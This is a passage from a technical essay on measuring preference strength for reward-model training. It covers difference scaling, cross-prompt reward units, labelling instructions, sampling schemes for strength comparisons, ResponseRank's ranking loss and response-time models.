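The researcher sets $\psi_1 = 0$ and $\psi_N = 1$ to fix the scale's arbitrary zero and unit, then searches for the other values and the $\sigma$ that make the answers most probable. Knoblauch (2011) notes that this is a probit analysis, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes.

Noise can even make the scale more precise, because it can help distinguish the two sets of gaps that perfect answers could not. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, a rater who compares B over C with C over D many times will call B over C stronger about 60 per cent of the time with the first set and 58 per cent with the second. But the same rater will call A over B stronger than B over D only 69 per cent of the time with the first set, and almost always with the second. How often a rater gives each answer therefore carries information about the sizes of the gaps that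 a single correct answer lacks.

This inference depends on the noise model. Maloney and Yang found that estimates based on normal errors stayed close to the truth for a range of other error distributions, so the assumed shape of the noise is less of a concern. The model also assumes that $\sigma$ is the same for every comparison, which would fail for an observer who finds some kinds of difference harder to judge.

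Gaël Obein and colleagues (2004), whose work Maloney and Knoblauch review, used the method to measure perceived gloss. They showed six observers ten black surfaces that ranged from matte to highly glossy. Each 45-minute session consisted of 210 comparisons of one pair with another. Perceived gloss rose quickly at the matte end, levelled off, and rose steeply again at the glossy end. Earlier methods had missed this second rise. The shape of the curve was similar across observers, whether they used one eye or two.

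Ten stimuli and 210 answers are far more than developers usually have for any one prompt. Maloney and Knoblauch say that most applications use at least ten stimuli and that nobody has systematically examined how accurate the estimates are with fewer. When a computer displays the stimuli, observers finish 210 trials in 5 to 15 minutes. That is a few seconds per trial, which is too short to read four chatbot responses.

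People seem able to compare one difference with another coherently. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) had the same judges compare two stimuli and compare two pairs of stimuli, sometimes by ratio and sometimes by difference. A single set of scale values, combined by subtraction, accounted for the order of the answers in all six tasks. This supports modelling preference strength as a difference between two rewards. A researcher can test whether a particular rater's answers fit such a model, and Knoblauch and Maloney, in *MLDS*, propose a check on the self-consistency of the fitted scale.

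The wording of the question can matter, however. Shi and Eskew (2023), in *Criterion effects in maximum likelihood difference scaling*, report that asking which pair is more similar is not always equivalent to asking which is more different. In preference training, asking raters which preference is stronger may likewise produce a different scale from asking which two responses are closer in quality.

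Machine-learning researchers study a more general version of the problem, called ordinal embedding, in which items must be placed as points in a space using only answers about which distances are larger. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, extends a 2014 result by Matthäus Kleindessner and Ulrike von Luxburg. Suppose the items fill a connected region more and more densely, and the answers cover every pair of distances. Then any arrangement that agrees with the answers approaches the true one, except that it may be shifted, rotated, reflected or uniformly stretched. The error shrinks at least in proportion to the largest gap the items leave in the region. Suppes and Winet's theorem is an early, related result for a continuum of points on a line. On a line, only the zero, the unit and which end is better remain undetermined, and an ordinary preference label shows which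 end is better.

Finding the arrangement is very hard in the worst case, but Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019), in *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, found that simple gradient-based methods usually do well. In about 500 experiments on 15 datasets, one of the simplest algorithms consistently reached the best possible value of its objective. So computation is unlikely to be the obstacle for preference training. A reward model also has the advantage that it can combine answers about similar responses, whereas ordinal embedding has no information about the items except the comparisons.

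### Preferences from different prompts

In all of these methods, the items belong to one set and share a scale. In preference training, the two preferences in a strength comparison usually concern different prompts, and each prompt could in principle have its own scale. If $r(x,y)$ is the true reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the question is whether the data can distinguish it from

$$r'(x,y) = s(x)\,r(x,y) + c(x)$$

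where $c(x)$ moves the zero of the prompt and the positive number $s(x)$ changes its unit.

Binary labels leave $c(x)$ undetermined because raters compare responses only within a prompt. They also leave $s(x)$ undetermined if each prompt has its own noise scale, as in the model that Khorasani and colleagues use. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model fixes $s(x)$ by assuming that rater noise is the same for every prompt, an assumption that the labels cannot confirm.

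The choice of zero is harmless because it cancels in every reward difference. The choice of unit matters more, because doubling it doubles every reward difference. This squares the factor $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$ by which the optimal policy under the penalised objective raises the odds of the better response. With a reward difference of 1 and $\beta = 1$, the factor would rise from 2.7 to 7.4. The relative size of the units for medical questions and birthday poems therefore determines how far training moves the model on one compared with the other.

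Comparing preference strength across prompts can put their reward differences on a common scale. Binary votes can't distinguish a reward difference of 0.2 on a prompt with a noise scale of 0.1 from a difference of 2 on a prompt with a noise scale of 1. If a rater compares the two preferences directly, and perceives the differences with independent normal errors whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 1, the rater will choose the larger difference about 96 per cent of the time. As long as the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, most answers will favour the larger difference, however noisy either prompt is.

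But if each prompt has only two responses, these comparisons reveal only the order of the strengths. Three preferences from three prompts would produce the same error-free answers whether their strengths were 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 100. Suppes and Winet's theorem requires gaps that add up, such as A–B and B–C making A–C, and a prompt with two responses has only one gap. Kaufmann and colleagues say that rankings of comparisons identify utility up to a linear transformation "under reasonable assumptions", but a dataset with one pair of responses per prompt doesn't meet Suppes and Winet's requirements. The sizes of the margins must then come from something else, such as the noise model or a network's tendency to treat similar responses alike.

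A developer could get around this by using one prompt as a ruler. Suppose raters judge five responses to a prompt to be equally spaced, giving four equal steps. If a preference from another prompt is stronger than one step but weaker than two, its strength is between 1 and 2 steps. If a preference from a third prompt is between three and four steps, it is between 1.5 and 4 times as strong as the first. Adding responses between the existing ones would narrow these ranges. The ruler must also cover the right range. If every step is larger than the difference between two poems, the comparisons show only that the poems differ by less than one step.

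Sun and colleagues propose, more radically, that raters compare responses to different prompts directly. They see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to one prompt, since a reward model maps any prompt and response to a number. A rater would have to decide, for instance, whether a correct drug dosage answers its prompt better than a clumsy birthday poem answers another. These judgments would give information about the zero point of each prompt's reward scale, which strength comparisons leave undetermined. Training a policy with the penalised objective does not require that information.

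Ellenberg and Jain give a reason to be wary of measuring the distance between very different items. In one of their examples, items form two tight clusters, one around 0 and the other around 1. Moving the second cluster a thousand units further away changes none of the answers about which of two items is closer to a third. They also imagine a list of words, half colours and half animals. People reliably say that red is more like blue than like bird, but an algorithm that places all the words in one space must also determine how many times further bird is from red than blue is. Ellenberg and Jain argue that we shouldn't expect or even want such a measurement. Responses to different prompts resemble these clusters, and the distance between a dosage and a poem may be no more meaningful than the distance between red and bird.

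### Whether raters have a common unit in mind

Tying the units of different prompts together assumes that a rater measures both preferences with the same unit. There is a clear way to define one. Two users have each asked a question, and the developer can give the better response to only one of them. The rater chooses between the bundle (A, D), in which the first user gets the better response, and the bundle (B, C), in which the second user does. The first bundle is worth more when $r(A) + r(D) > r(B) + r(C)$, which is the same as

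$$r(A) - r(B) > r(C) - r(D)$$

This is the housewife's trade with responses in place of appliances. It is also easier to assume here that the items are independent, because a stranger's poem doesn't affect the value of a correct dosage the way owning a toaster might affect the value of a waffle iron.

Raters who are asked which preference is stronger may use different standards. Suppose responses to a medical prompt vary in value over a range of 10, and the two shown differ by 3. Responses to a poetry prompt vary over a range of 1, and the two shown differ by 0.9. A rater who thinks about consequences will say that the medical preference is stronger. Another rater may judge each difference relative to the prompt's usual range and say that the poetry preference is stronger, because the poems differ by 90 per cent of that range and the medical responses by only 30 per cent. Both raters can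 satisfy every consistency axiom, so checking one rater's answers for contradictions would not reveal which standard that rater uses. Training on the second rater's answers would push the model towards giving every prompt's quality range equal weight.

Unrelated pairs are also harder to compare. Ellenberg and Jain prefer questions in which the two pairs share an item. They argue that it is easier to decide whether purple or green is closer to red than whether red resembles green more than a cow resembles a fish. They take the claim from earlier work on scaling and did not test it. The difficulty may be smaller for preference strength, since "better" is meant to be one quality, while colours resemble each other in different respects than animals do. But a rater who compares a preference about a dosage with one about a poem, rather than two about poems, also has to weigh accuracy against charm.

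One precaution is to compare only preferences that resemble each other, much as Kaufmann and colleagues compare response times only within one annotator's work. But if raters compare medical preferences only with medical ones and preferences about poems only with each other, their answers can't be used to determine how a unit of preference strength in medicine compares with one in poetry. That ratio again depends on the model's assumptions.

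A developer could test whether the precaution is needed by giving several raters the same questions, some within a topic and some across topics. If raters agree much less on the questions across topics, even when the gaps within each topic look equally clear, they probably don't share a unit for measuring strength. Rewording the question in terms of the two users might then help them agree.

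## Asking the question and choosing which preferences to pair

A developer collecting strength comparisons has to word a question and decide which preferences to pair. Chittepu and colleagues publish the full instructions they gave to GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. They also propose two schemes for pairing preferences, and the choice of scheme determines which preferences a model mostly trains on.

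### Settling the direction of each preference

Asking a rater how strong a preference is takes for granted which response in the pair is better. GPT-4.1-mini gets this information from the dataset. For each preference, it sees a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" response. The instructions define the chosen response as better and give the model no way to report a mislabeled pair.

Suppose the dataset marks C as chosen and D as rejected, but D is far better. A rater who looks only at how much the two responses differ will report a very strong preference. C over D then enters the training data as the stronger preference, and training pushes the model strongly toward the worse response. The developer can prevent this by having the rater first pick the better response in each pair, or by adding the answer option "the rejected response is better".

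Raters who disagree with one of the labels can also follow a simple rule. Gerasimou (2020), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, studies how to divide goods among people who can rank improvements but can't put numbers on them. In his framework, a person prefers a to b when moving from b to a is a bigger improvement than moving from a to b, so direction is a special case of strength. A mislabelled preference has negative strength, so a rater who disagrees only with the label on C over D should always answer that A over B is stronger. If both labels look wrong, the developer should correct them before asking about strength.

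### Defining "stronger"

Gerasimou suggests asking, "Do you prefer a to b more than you prefer c to d?" The instructions to GPT-4.1-mini are less direct. In them, a preference counts as stronger if there is a "large discrepancy" between the two responses, meaning that the chosen one is "clearly better".

Neither "very different" nor "clearly better" means quite the same as "much better". Two responses can be very different but equally good, and one response can be clearly but only slightly better than another, as when the only difference is one spelling mistake.

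The instructions include one worked example. In preference A, the prompt asks for a short poem about dogs. The chosen poem is about a faithful dog, while the rejected poem never names its subject but mentions whiskers, silent paws and "tiger eyes". In preference B, the prompt asks whether a dog or a cat has two hands. The chosen response explains that both have four paws, and the rejected one is "This is an invalid question." According to the analysis, A is stronger because there is a large discrepancy between a poem about dogs and one about cats, whereas both answers in B are correct.

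A is a defensible answer because a poem about a cat fails the request. But the analysis emphasises the difference in subject. If the prompt had asked for a poem about any pet, the same difference would not make either poem better, yet a model that copied the printed reasoning could still call the preference strong.

The analysis of B uses a different standard, correctness. A reader who cared about helpfulness might see a wide gap between the responses in B, because the rejected one gives the user no information about paws. The two halves of the example suggest that a preference is strong when the rejected response fails the task and weak when both responses pass. This rule gives the labeller little help when both responses pass but one is much more useful, or when both fail but one is dangerous.

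The stronger preference in the example also happens to come first and have much longer responses. The instructions tell the model to ignore position and length, but both predict the right answer in the only example it sees. A better set of examples would include a strong preference between nearly identical texts, such as two dosages that differ by a decimal point, and a weak preference between very different ones, such as two good poems on different subjects. Some of the stronger preferences should have short responses, and some should come second. Asking which of two users should get the better response, if only one can, would avoid the word "discrepancy".

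GPT-4.1-mini must give its answer on the first line and a short explanation on the second. Because language models write text in order, the explanation can't improve the answer. The prompt could just as easily ask for the explanation first. The explanations are still useful for auditing, because a developer can read a few hundred and count how many cite a difference in topic rather than quality.

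Chittepu and colleagues did not test these instructions on people. People might do better with them, because they would probably understand "stronger" without the example, or they might do worse, because they tire of reading four responses at a time.

### Allowing ties

GPT-4.1-mini can answer A, B or C, where C means that the two preferences are equally strong or that it cannot tell which is stronger. A developer can't train on C answers because the loss needs a stronger and a weaker preference in every pair. Chittepu and colleagues do not report how many C answers GPT-4.1-mini gave.

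It would be better to offer "equally strong" and "cannot tell" as separate answers. "Equally strong" is a judgement about the preferences, and developers need it to find the midpoint of a scale. "Cannot tell" may only mean that the rater doesn't know enough about the subject, such as drug dosages, in which case another rater could answer.

The share of ties affects both the cost and the make-up of the dataset. Suppose we rank all preferences by strength, and a rater calls a tie whenever two are within 10 percentile points of each other. If the developer pairs preferences at random, 19 per cent of the questions will end in a tie. The developer pays for those answers and then discards them, which leaves no comparisons between preferences of similar strength.

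A rater who must choose but sees no difference will answer at random. The developer can't tell that answer from a considered one unless several raters answer the same question.

### Varying the order and repeating questions

A model told to avoid position bias may still show it. Suppose a labeller picks whichever preference comes first on 20 per cent of questions, regardless of content, and answers the rest correctly. If the developer randomises the order, half of those answers will be right by chance, so 10 per cent of the labels will be wrong. If the developer asks every question in both orders, the labeller will give contradictory answers on exactly that 20 per cent, and the developer can treat those pairs as ties. This doubles the number of questions, which is practical with a small language model. With human raters, it makes more sense to randomise the order throughout and ask only a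 sample of questions in both orders. Chittepu and colleagues report no test of this kind.

Repeating a question word for word shows how consistent people's answers are, if enough time has passed for them to forget their first answer. It is less informative with a language model, which will usually give the same answer to the same text when random sampling is turned off. Swapping the order of the two options or rewording the question is a better test of a model's consistency.

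A developer can also check answers for cycles. If a rater says that preference 1 is stronger than 2, 2 is stronger than 3, and 3 is stronger than 1, at least one answer is wrong. A rater who tossed a coin for each answer would, on average, produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The developer has to deliberately choose pairs that form triples, because if we draw 120,000 pairs at random from 60,000 preferences, we should expect only about eleven complete triples.

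Some questions have a known answer. If a rater has ranked three responses to the same prompt with A first, B second and C third, the preference for A over C must be stronger than the preference for A over B, because the gap between A and C includes the gap between A and B. A rater who often gets these questions wrong is either not paying attention or not judging strength. However, these questions are easier than most because the two preferences share response A, so accuracy on them will overstate how accurate raters are on other questions.

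### How many questions there are

A set of $N$ preferences contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, or about 1.8 billion for the roughly 60,000 preferences in UltraFeedback. Chittepu and colleagues collect only $kN$ comparisons, where $k$ is a small number (2 by default), so they use about one possible pair in 15,000.

Two answers per preference are far too few to put all the preferences in order. Sorting 60,000 preferences takes at least 866,000 error-free answers in the worst case, or more than 14 per preference. With two per preference, the developer learns which preference is stronger only in scattered pairs, and relies on the model to generalise from them.

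Several responses to the same prompt make ordering cheaper. Gerasimou shows that, once we know how a person ranks $n$ options, we can find the order of all the improvements between them in quadratic time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to $n^2$. One way to do this is to have the rater repeatedly pick the strongest preference that remains. With four responses, A to D in descending order of quality, there are six preferences. A over D must be the strongest, so nobody needs to ask about it. The rater first chooses between A over C and B over D, then continues down the list, and the last preference needs no question either. In general, this takes

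$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} - 2$$

picks, which is four when $n = 4$ and eight when $n = 5$. Some picks are choices among three or more preferences, so they demand more than a yes-or-no answer. Still, that is less than one pick per preference, and the rater has only four or five responses to read.

When each prompt has only two responses, no gap between responses contains another, so the developer can't infer any answers until the rater has given some.

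### Random and iterative sampling

In random sampling, the developer draws random pairs of preferences and asks which preference in each pair is stronger. In iterative sampling, the developer compares each preference with others until it has been the stronger one $k$ times, and keeps only those $k$ comparisons. Both schemes produce $kN$ comparisons for $N$ preferences, but they differ in which preferences appear as the stronger and which as the weaker.

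The roles matter because the loss only pushes apart the responses in the stronger preference, while the weaker one supplies the margin. If a preference is never the stronger one in its pairs, the loss never directly pushes its responses apart.

Let $q$ be the share of preferences weaker than a given one, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. Random sampling produces $kN$ pairs, so each preference appears $2k$ times on average. Its partner is weaker with probability $q$, so it is the stronger member about $2kq$ times. When $k = 2$, preferences in the weakest tenth are the stronger member 0.2 times on average, and those in the strongest tenth 3.8 times. Iterative sampling makes every preference the stronger member exactly twice, except the very weakest, which have too few weaker partners.

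The table gives the average number of appearances in each role when $k = 2$.

| Preferences | Random: as stronger | Random: as weaker | Iterative: as stronger | Iterative: as weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest tenth | 0.2 | 3.8 | 2 | 6.6 |
| Middle tenth | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Strongest tenth | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 |

Random sampling therefore gives more weight to strong preferences without measuring strength. The weight depends on rank, so the strongest preference in the dataset counts only slightly more than the next, even if it is ten times as strong. At $k = 2$, about a quarter of all preferences are never the stronger member of a pair, including more than 80 per cent of the weakest tenth. Discarding ties makes this worse. If raters call a tie whenever two preferences are within 10 percentile points of each other, and the developer doesn't replace the lost pairs, no preference in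 the weakest tenth is ever the stronger member.

The schemes also take their margins from different parts of the strength order. In random sampling, the weaker member of a pair is the lower of two random draws, so its average quantile is 1/3. In iterative sampling, the stronger member can be anywhere in the order and the weaker one anywhere below it, so the weaker member's average quantile is 1/4. As a result, iterative sampling takes a third of its margins from the weakest tenth of preferences, compared with 19 per cent for random sampling.

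In the experiments by Chittepu and colleagues, models trained with iterative sampling were better at recognising preferred responses in UltraFeedback, and models trained with random sampling wrote better responses. They offer a theoretical explanation, which is a bound on how often a linear reward model puts two responses in the wrong order. The bound contains the term

$$\frac{2\Lambda R}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m_i^2}}$$

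where $n$ is now the number of training examples, $m_i$ is the margin of example $i$, and $\Lambda$ and $R$ limit the size of the model's weights and of its inputs. Small margins dominate the sum, since a margin of 0.1 adds a hundred times as much as a margin of 1. Iterative sampling produces more small margins, so its bound is looser.

This explanation is not convincing. The bound concerns errors in ordering responses on examples from the same distribution as the training data, which is the one test on which iterative sampling did better. It doesn't cover data unlike the training set, where Chittepu and colleagues say the effect is more pronounced. The simpler explanation, which they also give, is that iterative sampling devotes more of the training to weak and possibly mislabelled preferences.

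### What iterative sampling costs with real raters

In their main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues could build both kinds of dataset without asking raters, because they read the strengths off UltraFeedback's scores. For a developer who has to ask raters, iterative sampling would be much more expensive than random sampling. A preference at quantile $q$ needs about $k/q$ questions to collect $k$ weaker partners. With $k = 2$, that is 4 questions for a preference at the median and 200 for one at the first percentile. The average over 60,000 preferences is about 20, compared with 2 under random sampling. The rater can keep one preference in view while its potential partners change, which roughly halves the reading, but the total reading is still several times that of random sampling.

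Iterative sampling also raises the share of wrong labels. It keeps a comparison only if the rater calls the chosen preference stronger, so it keeps a disproportionate number of mistakes about weak preferences. For example, a preference at the fifth percentile is stronger than its partner in 5 per cent of questions. A rater who is wrong 15 per cent of the time will correctly call it stronger in 4.25 per cent of all questions and wrongly call it stronger in 14.25 per cent. About 77 per cent of the comparisons kept for this preference are therefore wrong. Over the whole dataset, the error rate rises from 15 to about 24 per cent.

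Real raters make fewer mistakes when the gap is wide, so the true figure would probably be lower. But it could be higher if the developer always shows the chosen preference first, because a rater who favours the first position will give it false wins. Chittepu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping some at random, but they did this after choosing the pairs, so the test doesn't reproduce this selection of errors.

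When they collected labels from GPT-4.1-mini, they used only random sampling, on 5,000 preferences with $k = 2$, because such labels are far easier to obtain. Their reasoning seems right, and the selection of errors is another reason to sample randomly.

### How many comparisons to collect per preference

Chittepu and colleagues tested values of $k$ from 1 to 16 on a subset of 7,500 preferences, with the model Llama-3.2-3B and comparisons derived from UltraFeedback's scores. They measured how often another model, UltraRM, gave the trained model's response a higher reward than the response of a model trained with ordinary DPO.

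| Comparisons per preference ($k$) | Total comparisons | Win rate, random sampling | Win rate, iterative sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 | 57% | 55% |
| 2 | 15,000 | 71% | 68% |
| 4 | 30,000 | 77% | 77% |
| 8 | 60,000 | 77% | 75% |
| 16 | 120,000 | 72% | 69% |

The win rate rose steeply up to $k = 4$ but had fallen by $k = 16$. As $k$ increased, the models' accuracy at recognising preferred responses fell from 67 to 63 per cent under iterative sampling and stayed between 65 and 67 per cent under random sampling. Chittepu and colleagues recommend a $k$ of 1 or 2 for models that judge responses and 4 or 8 for models that write them.

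We can't tell from these results how much of the improvement comes from the comparisons themselves. Each model trained once through its dataset, so a larger $k$ also meant more training. At the batch size of 64 that their settings imply, the model with $k = 1$ received about 117 updates and the model with $k = 16$ about 1,875. Ordinary DPO trained on the 7,500 preferences alone, so it also received about 117 updates.

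The comparison is fairest at $k = 1$, where every method gets the same number of updates. Strength comparisons chosen by random sampling won 57 per cent of the time, about the same as DPO with a fixed margin of 1 (56 per cent), even though a fixed margin contains no information about strength. DPO with margins taken from the UltraFeedback scores won 60 per cent.

Poor coverage of the preferences can't be the main reason a small $k$ does poorly. With random sampling, about 43 per cent of preferences are never the stronger member of a pair at $k = 1$, compared with only about 12 per cent at $k = 4$. But iterative sampling makes nearly every preference the stronger member once even at $k = 1$, and its win rate there was 55 per cent. The extra training that comes with a larger $k$ is therefore a serious candidate. Training one model for eight passes over the comparisons from $k = 1$, and another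 for one pass over those from $k = 8$, would separate the two explanations.

The decline at $k = 16$ could likewise come from too much training on the same 7,500 preferences. The decline is probably not noise. Chittepu and colleagues give no error bars for this test, but the win rate of random sampling varied by only about one point between runs in their main experiment.

If raters are paid, moving from $k = 2$ to $k = 4$ on this dataset would mean buying another 15,000 comparisons to gain 6 points under random sampling. Before buying them, a developer should check whether a second pass over the existing comparisons produces the same gain.

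### Easy comparisons or informative ones

So far, the developer has chosen pairs without looking at their content. The developer could instead select the pairs that will teach the model most. Comparing preferences of nearly equal strength fixes their positions most precisely, but raters also find those comparisons hardest.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) makes the argument for hard questions in a related setting, inferring what a person values from their yes-or-no decisions. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who has a perfectly accurate negative test, so the decision not to quarantine reveals nothing about the person who makes it. When the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people may decide differently, depending on how they weigh public health against freedom of movement.

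Laidlaw and Russell model a person as acting whenever the probability of disease exceeds a personal threshold $c$. To locate the threshold to within $\epsilon$, an observer needs a number of decisions proportional to $1/(p_c\,\epsilon)$, where $p_c$ measures how many of the cases lie close to the threshold. If every case is clear-cut, $p_c$ is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

Strength comparisons work much the same way. Suppose a preference has a true strength of 3. Learning that it is stronger than a preference of strength 2.5 narrows down its strength a good deal, whereas a comparison with one of strength 0.2 hardly helps. The right margin is also much closer to 2.5 than to 0.2.

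In the simplest version of Laidlaw and Russell's model, the person applies the threshold perfectly, so a decision just above it is as reliable as any other. They also analyse people who decide less well, for example by ignoring some of the evidence, but not people who answer at random when a case is close. A rater comparing preferences with strengths of 3 and 2.9 may do little better than chance.

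Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, take the opposite side. They teach legged robots to walk from people's choices between pairs of movements, and point out that a person who can't tell which movement is better gives no usable label. Their system therefore trains a second model on the questions people marked as indistinguishable, uses it to predict which new questions people will be able to answer, and asks those more often. They report that their robots learned from fewer questions than with earlier methods. However, the system also trains a new walking policy from scratch after each round and rewards it for being easy to tell apart from the others, so easier questions may not explain all of the improvement. A developer with a fixed preference dataset can copy only the part that selects questions.

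Separating the model's uncertainty from the rater's resolves part of the conflict. Kadokawa and colleagues describe a common method, uncertainty sampling, which picks the questions on which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50 per cent. A model can be uncertain because the two preferences are equally strong, or because it has learned nothing about the subject, such as drug dosages. In the second case, a rater may find the answer obvious.

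If the rater perceives the value of each response with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1, as in an earlier example, the rater picks the stronger preference 69 per cent of the time when the strengths differ by 1, and 98 per cent when they differ by 4.

| Model's prediction before asking | Difference in strength | Information in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.11 bits |
| 50% | 4 | 0.84 bits |
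| 95%, and correct | 4 | 0.21 bits |

A developer learns most from a question when the model can't predict the answer and the rater is sure of it. A developer who looks only at the model's uncertainty can't distinguish the first row of the table from the second, and may collect many near-ties. Even a question whose answer the model can already predict with 95 per cent confidence provides about twice as much information as a near-tie. These figures measure only what the developer learns about which preference is stronger. Close comparisons also give a more precise estimate of how much stronger it is, so the ideal difference in strength is somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

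Random sampling already gives a reasonable balance, since 81 per cent of its pairs are more than 10 percentile points apart. Iterative sampling produces more close pairs, with a third within that distance. To improve on random sampling, a developer could train a small model on the tie answers from a first batch, as Kadokawa and colleagues do with indistinguishable movements. The developer could then pick questions on which the reward model's prediction is uncertain and a tie is unlikely, which is another reason to record ties instead of discarding them.

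Selecting questions changes how often each preference appears in each role, so the frequencies derived for random sampling no longer hold. A rule that avoids ties will tend to leave the weakest preferences without any wins, much as discarding ties does. The developer should count these appearances after each batch and keep a share of the questions random. The random questions also give an unbiased estimate of how often raters agree, because agreement on questions chosen to be easy will be higher than on the dataset as a whole.

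## Turning a ranking of preferences into reward differences

A strength comparison puts two preferences in order. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, ranks several preferences by strength at once and trains a reward model to reproduce the ranking. Raters don't have to answer questions about strength, because the developer can build the ranking from any signal that tends to rise or fall with strength, such as the time a rater took to choose.

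### From a strength signal to a loss

The developer first divides the preferences into groups in which the signal is comparable. If the signal is response time, each group might hold one rater's preferences. The method uses only the order within each group, so differences in speed between raters don't distort the results.

Next, the developer sorts each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. A ranking can't contain ties, so the developer splits a group with ties into smaller rankings and spreads the tied preferences among them. Each ranking must also fit into a single training batch, because the loss compares all the preferences in the ranking.

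The developer then adds an anchor, an imaginary item with a fixed score of 0, at the bottom of each ranking. Ranking every preference above the anchor trains the model to make all the reward differences positive. Without the anchor, reward differences of 1.0 and 0.4 would fit a ranking of two preferences no better than −1.0 and −1.6, even though the negative differences would mean that the model favours the rejected response in both pairs.

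The last step is to fit a Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. At each step, the chance of choosing an item from those that remain is proportional to the exponential of its score. The scores here are the reward differences $s_1, \dots, s_k$, listed from the strongest preference to the weakest, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{s_i}}$$

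The 1 in the denominator is the anchor, since $e^0 = 1$. If a group contains only one preference, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_1}}{1 + e^{s_1}} = -\log \sigma(s_1)$$

which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A developer who has a strength signal for only part of a dataset can therefore put each remaining preference in a group of its own.

### A group of two

Suppose a group contains two preferences, and the model gives the stronger one a reward difference of 1.0 and the weaker one 0.4. The probability of choosing the stronger preference first is $e^{1.0}/(e^{1.0} + e^{0.4} + 1) = 0.522$. The probability of then choosing the weaker preference before the anchor is $e^{0.4}/(e^{0.4} + 1) = 0.599$. The probability of the ranking is $0.522 \times 0.599 = 0.312$, so the loss is 1.16.

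The gradient for the stronger preference is $-(1 - 0.522) = -0.478$. The gradient for the weaker preference is $0.286 - 0.401 = -0.115$, where 0.286 comes from ranking it below the stronger preference and −0.401 from ranking it above the anchor. Training therefore still widens the weaker preference's reward difference, but only slightly.

| Loss | Gradient for the stronger preference (1.0) | Gradient for the weaker preference (0.4) |
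|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on each preference | −0.269 | −0.401 |
| Weaker reward difference as a fixed margin | −0.354 | 0 |
| ResponseRank | −0.478 | −0.115 |

Bradley-Terry updates the model more on the weaker preference than on the stronger one, because the model's reward difference is smaller for the weaker pair. Chittepu and colleagues use the weaker preference's reward difference as the margin for the stronger one, but treat that margin as a constant when they compute the gradient. Because of this step, called a stop-gradient, the weaker preference produces no update in this comparison. ResponseRank uses both, but most of its update comes from the stronger one.

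The ranking also limits how far the model should separate the responses in the weaker preference. If the stronger preference has a reward difference of $s_1$, the loss is lowest when the weaker one has

$$s_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + e^{s_1})$$

For $s_1 = 1.0$ this is 0.66, and training would narrow any weaker reward difference above that value. For large $s_1$ the formula gives about half of $s_1$. This ratio comes from the Plackett-Luce formula and would be the same whether the rater's weaker preference was nearly as strong as the other or a hundredth as strong. With one pair of responses per prompt, the order of strengths does not determine their sizes (the requirements of Suppes and Winet's theorem are not met), and this limit applies to ResponseRank too. Its reward differences carry more information than the order of a single group only because the network fits many overlapping groups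 at once. There is also no upper limit on $s_1$, because the gradient for the stronger preference is always negative.

For larger groups, we can treat a ranking as a set of pairs, as Kaufmann and colleagues do. Pairing a preference with the anchor gives its Bradley-Terry loss. Pairing two preferences gives $-\log \sigma(s_i - s_j)$. This is the margin loss of Chittepu and colleagues without the stop-gradient, so it trains both reward differences. A ranking of five preferences contains ten pairs, not counting those with the anchor.

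A developer who has collected explicit strength comparisons could therefore train on them as groups of two. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, asking raters which of two pairs is easier to judge, but their own experiments use only signals attached to single preferences.

### How response time relates to strength

People usually decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of choice in psychology, explains this by assuming that people gradually accumulate noisy evidence. The evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward difference $\Delta r$, while noise pushes it in both directions. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a barrier at $a$ or $-a$, where $a$ is larger for more cautious people.

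Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of this model. It gives the probability of choosing the better option and the average decision time:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2a\,\Delta r}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a \tanh(a\,\Delta r)}{\Delta r}$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a scale factor of $2a$. The table shows what both formulas give for $a = 1$.

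| Reward difference | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Choices are more informative about weak preferences, and decision times about strong ones. When the reward difference rises from 0 to 0.2, the share of votes moves by ten points, but the average decision time hardly changes. When the difference rises from 2 to 4, the average time falls by half, but almost everyone makes the same choice in both cases, so it would take a couple of hundred votes to notice the change.

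Choices and response times together give the reward difference directly. If we code the choice $Y$ as 1 for one option and −1 for the other, and $T$ is the response time, then $\mathbb{E}[Y]/\mathbb{E}[T] = \Delta r / a$. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear reward models, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the estimate uses only choices, but polynomially when it also uses response times. In the simplest case, where raters judge the same pair repeatedly and $a$ is 1, their formulas imply that matching the precision of an estimate that uses both takes 1.8 times as many judgements with choices alone at a reward difference of 1, and about 186 times as many at a difference of 4.

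Preference datasets rarely have repeated judgements, so the developer has to train a model $t$ to predict the average time for each pair. The obvious loss is then $(Y - r\,t)^2$, where $r$ is the reward difference to be learned, but any error in $t$ goes straight into $r$. Sawarni and colleagues correct for this with a rough first estimate of the reward difference, $\tilde r$, which can come from ordinary training on choices:

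$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}} = \big(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\big)^2$$

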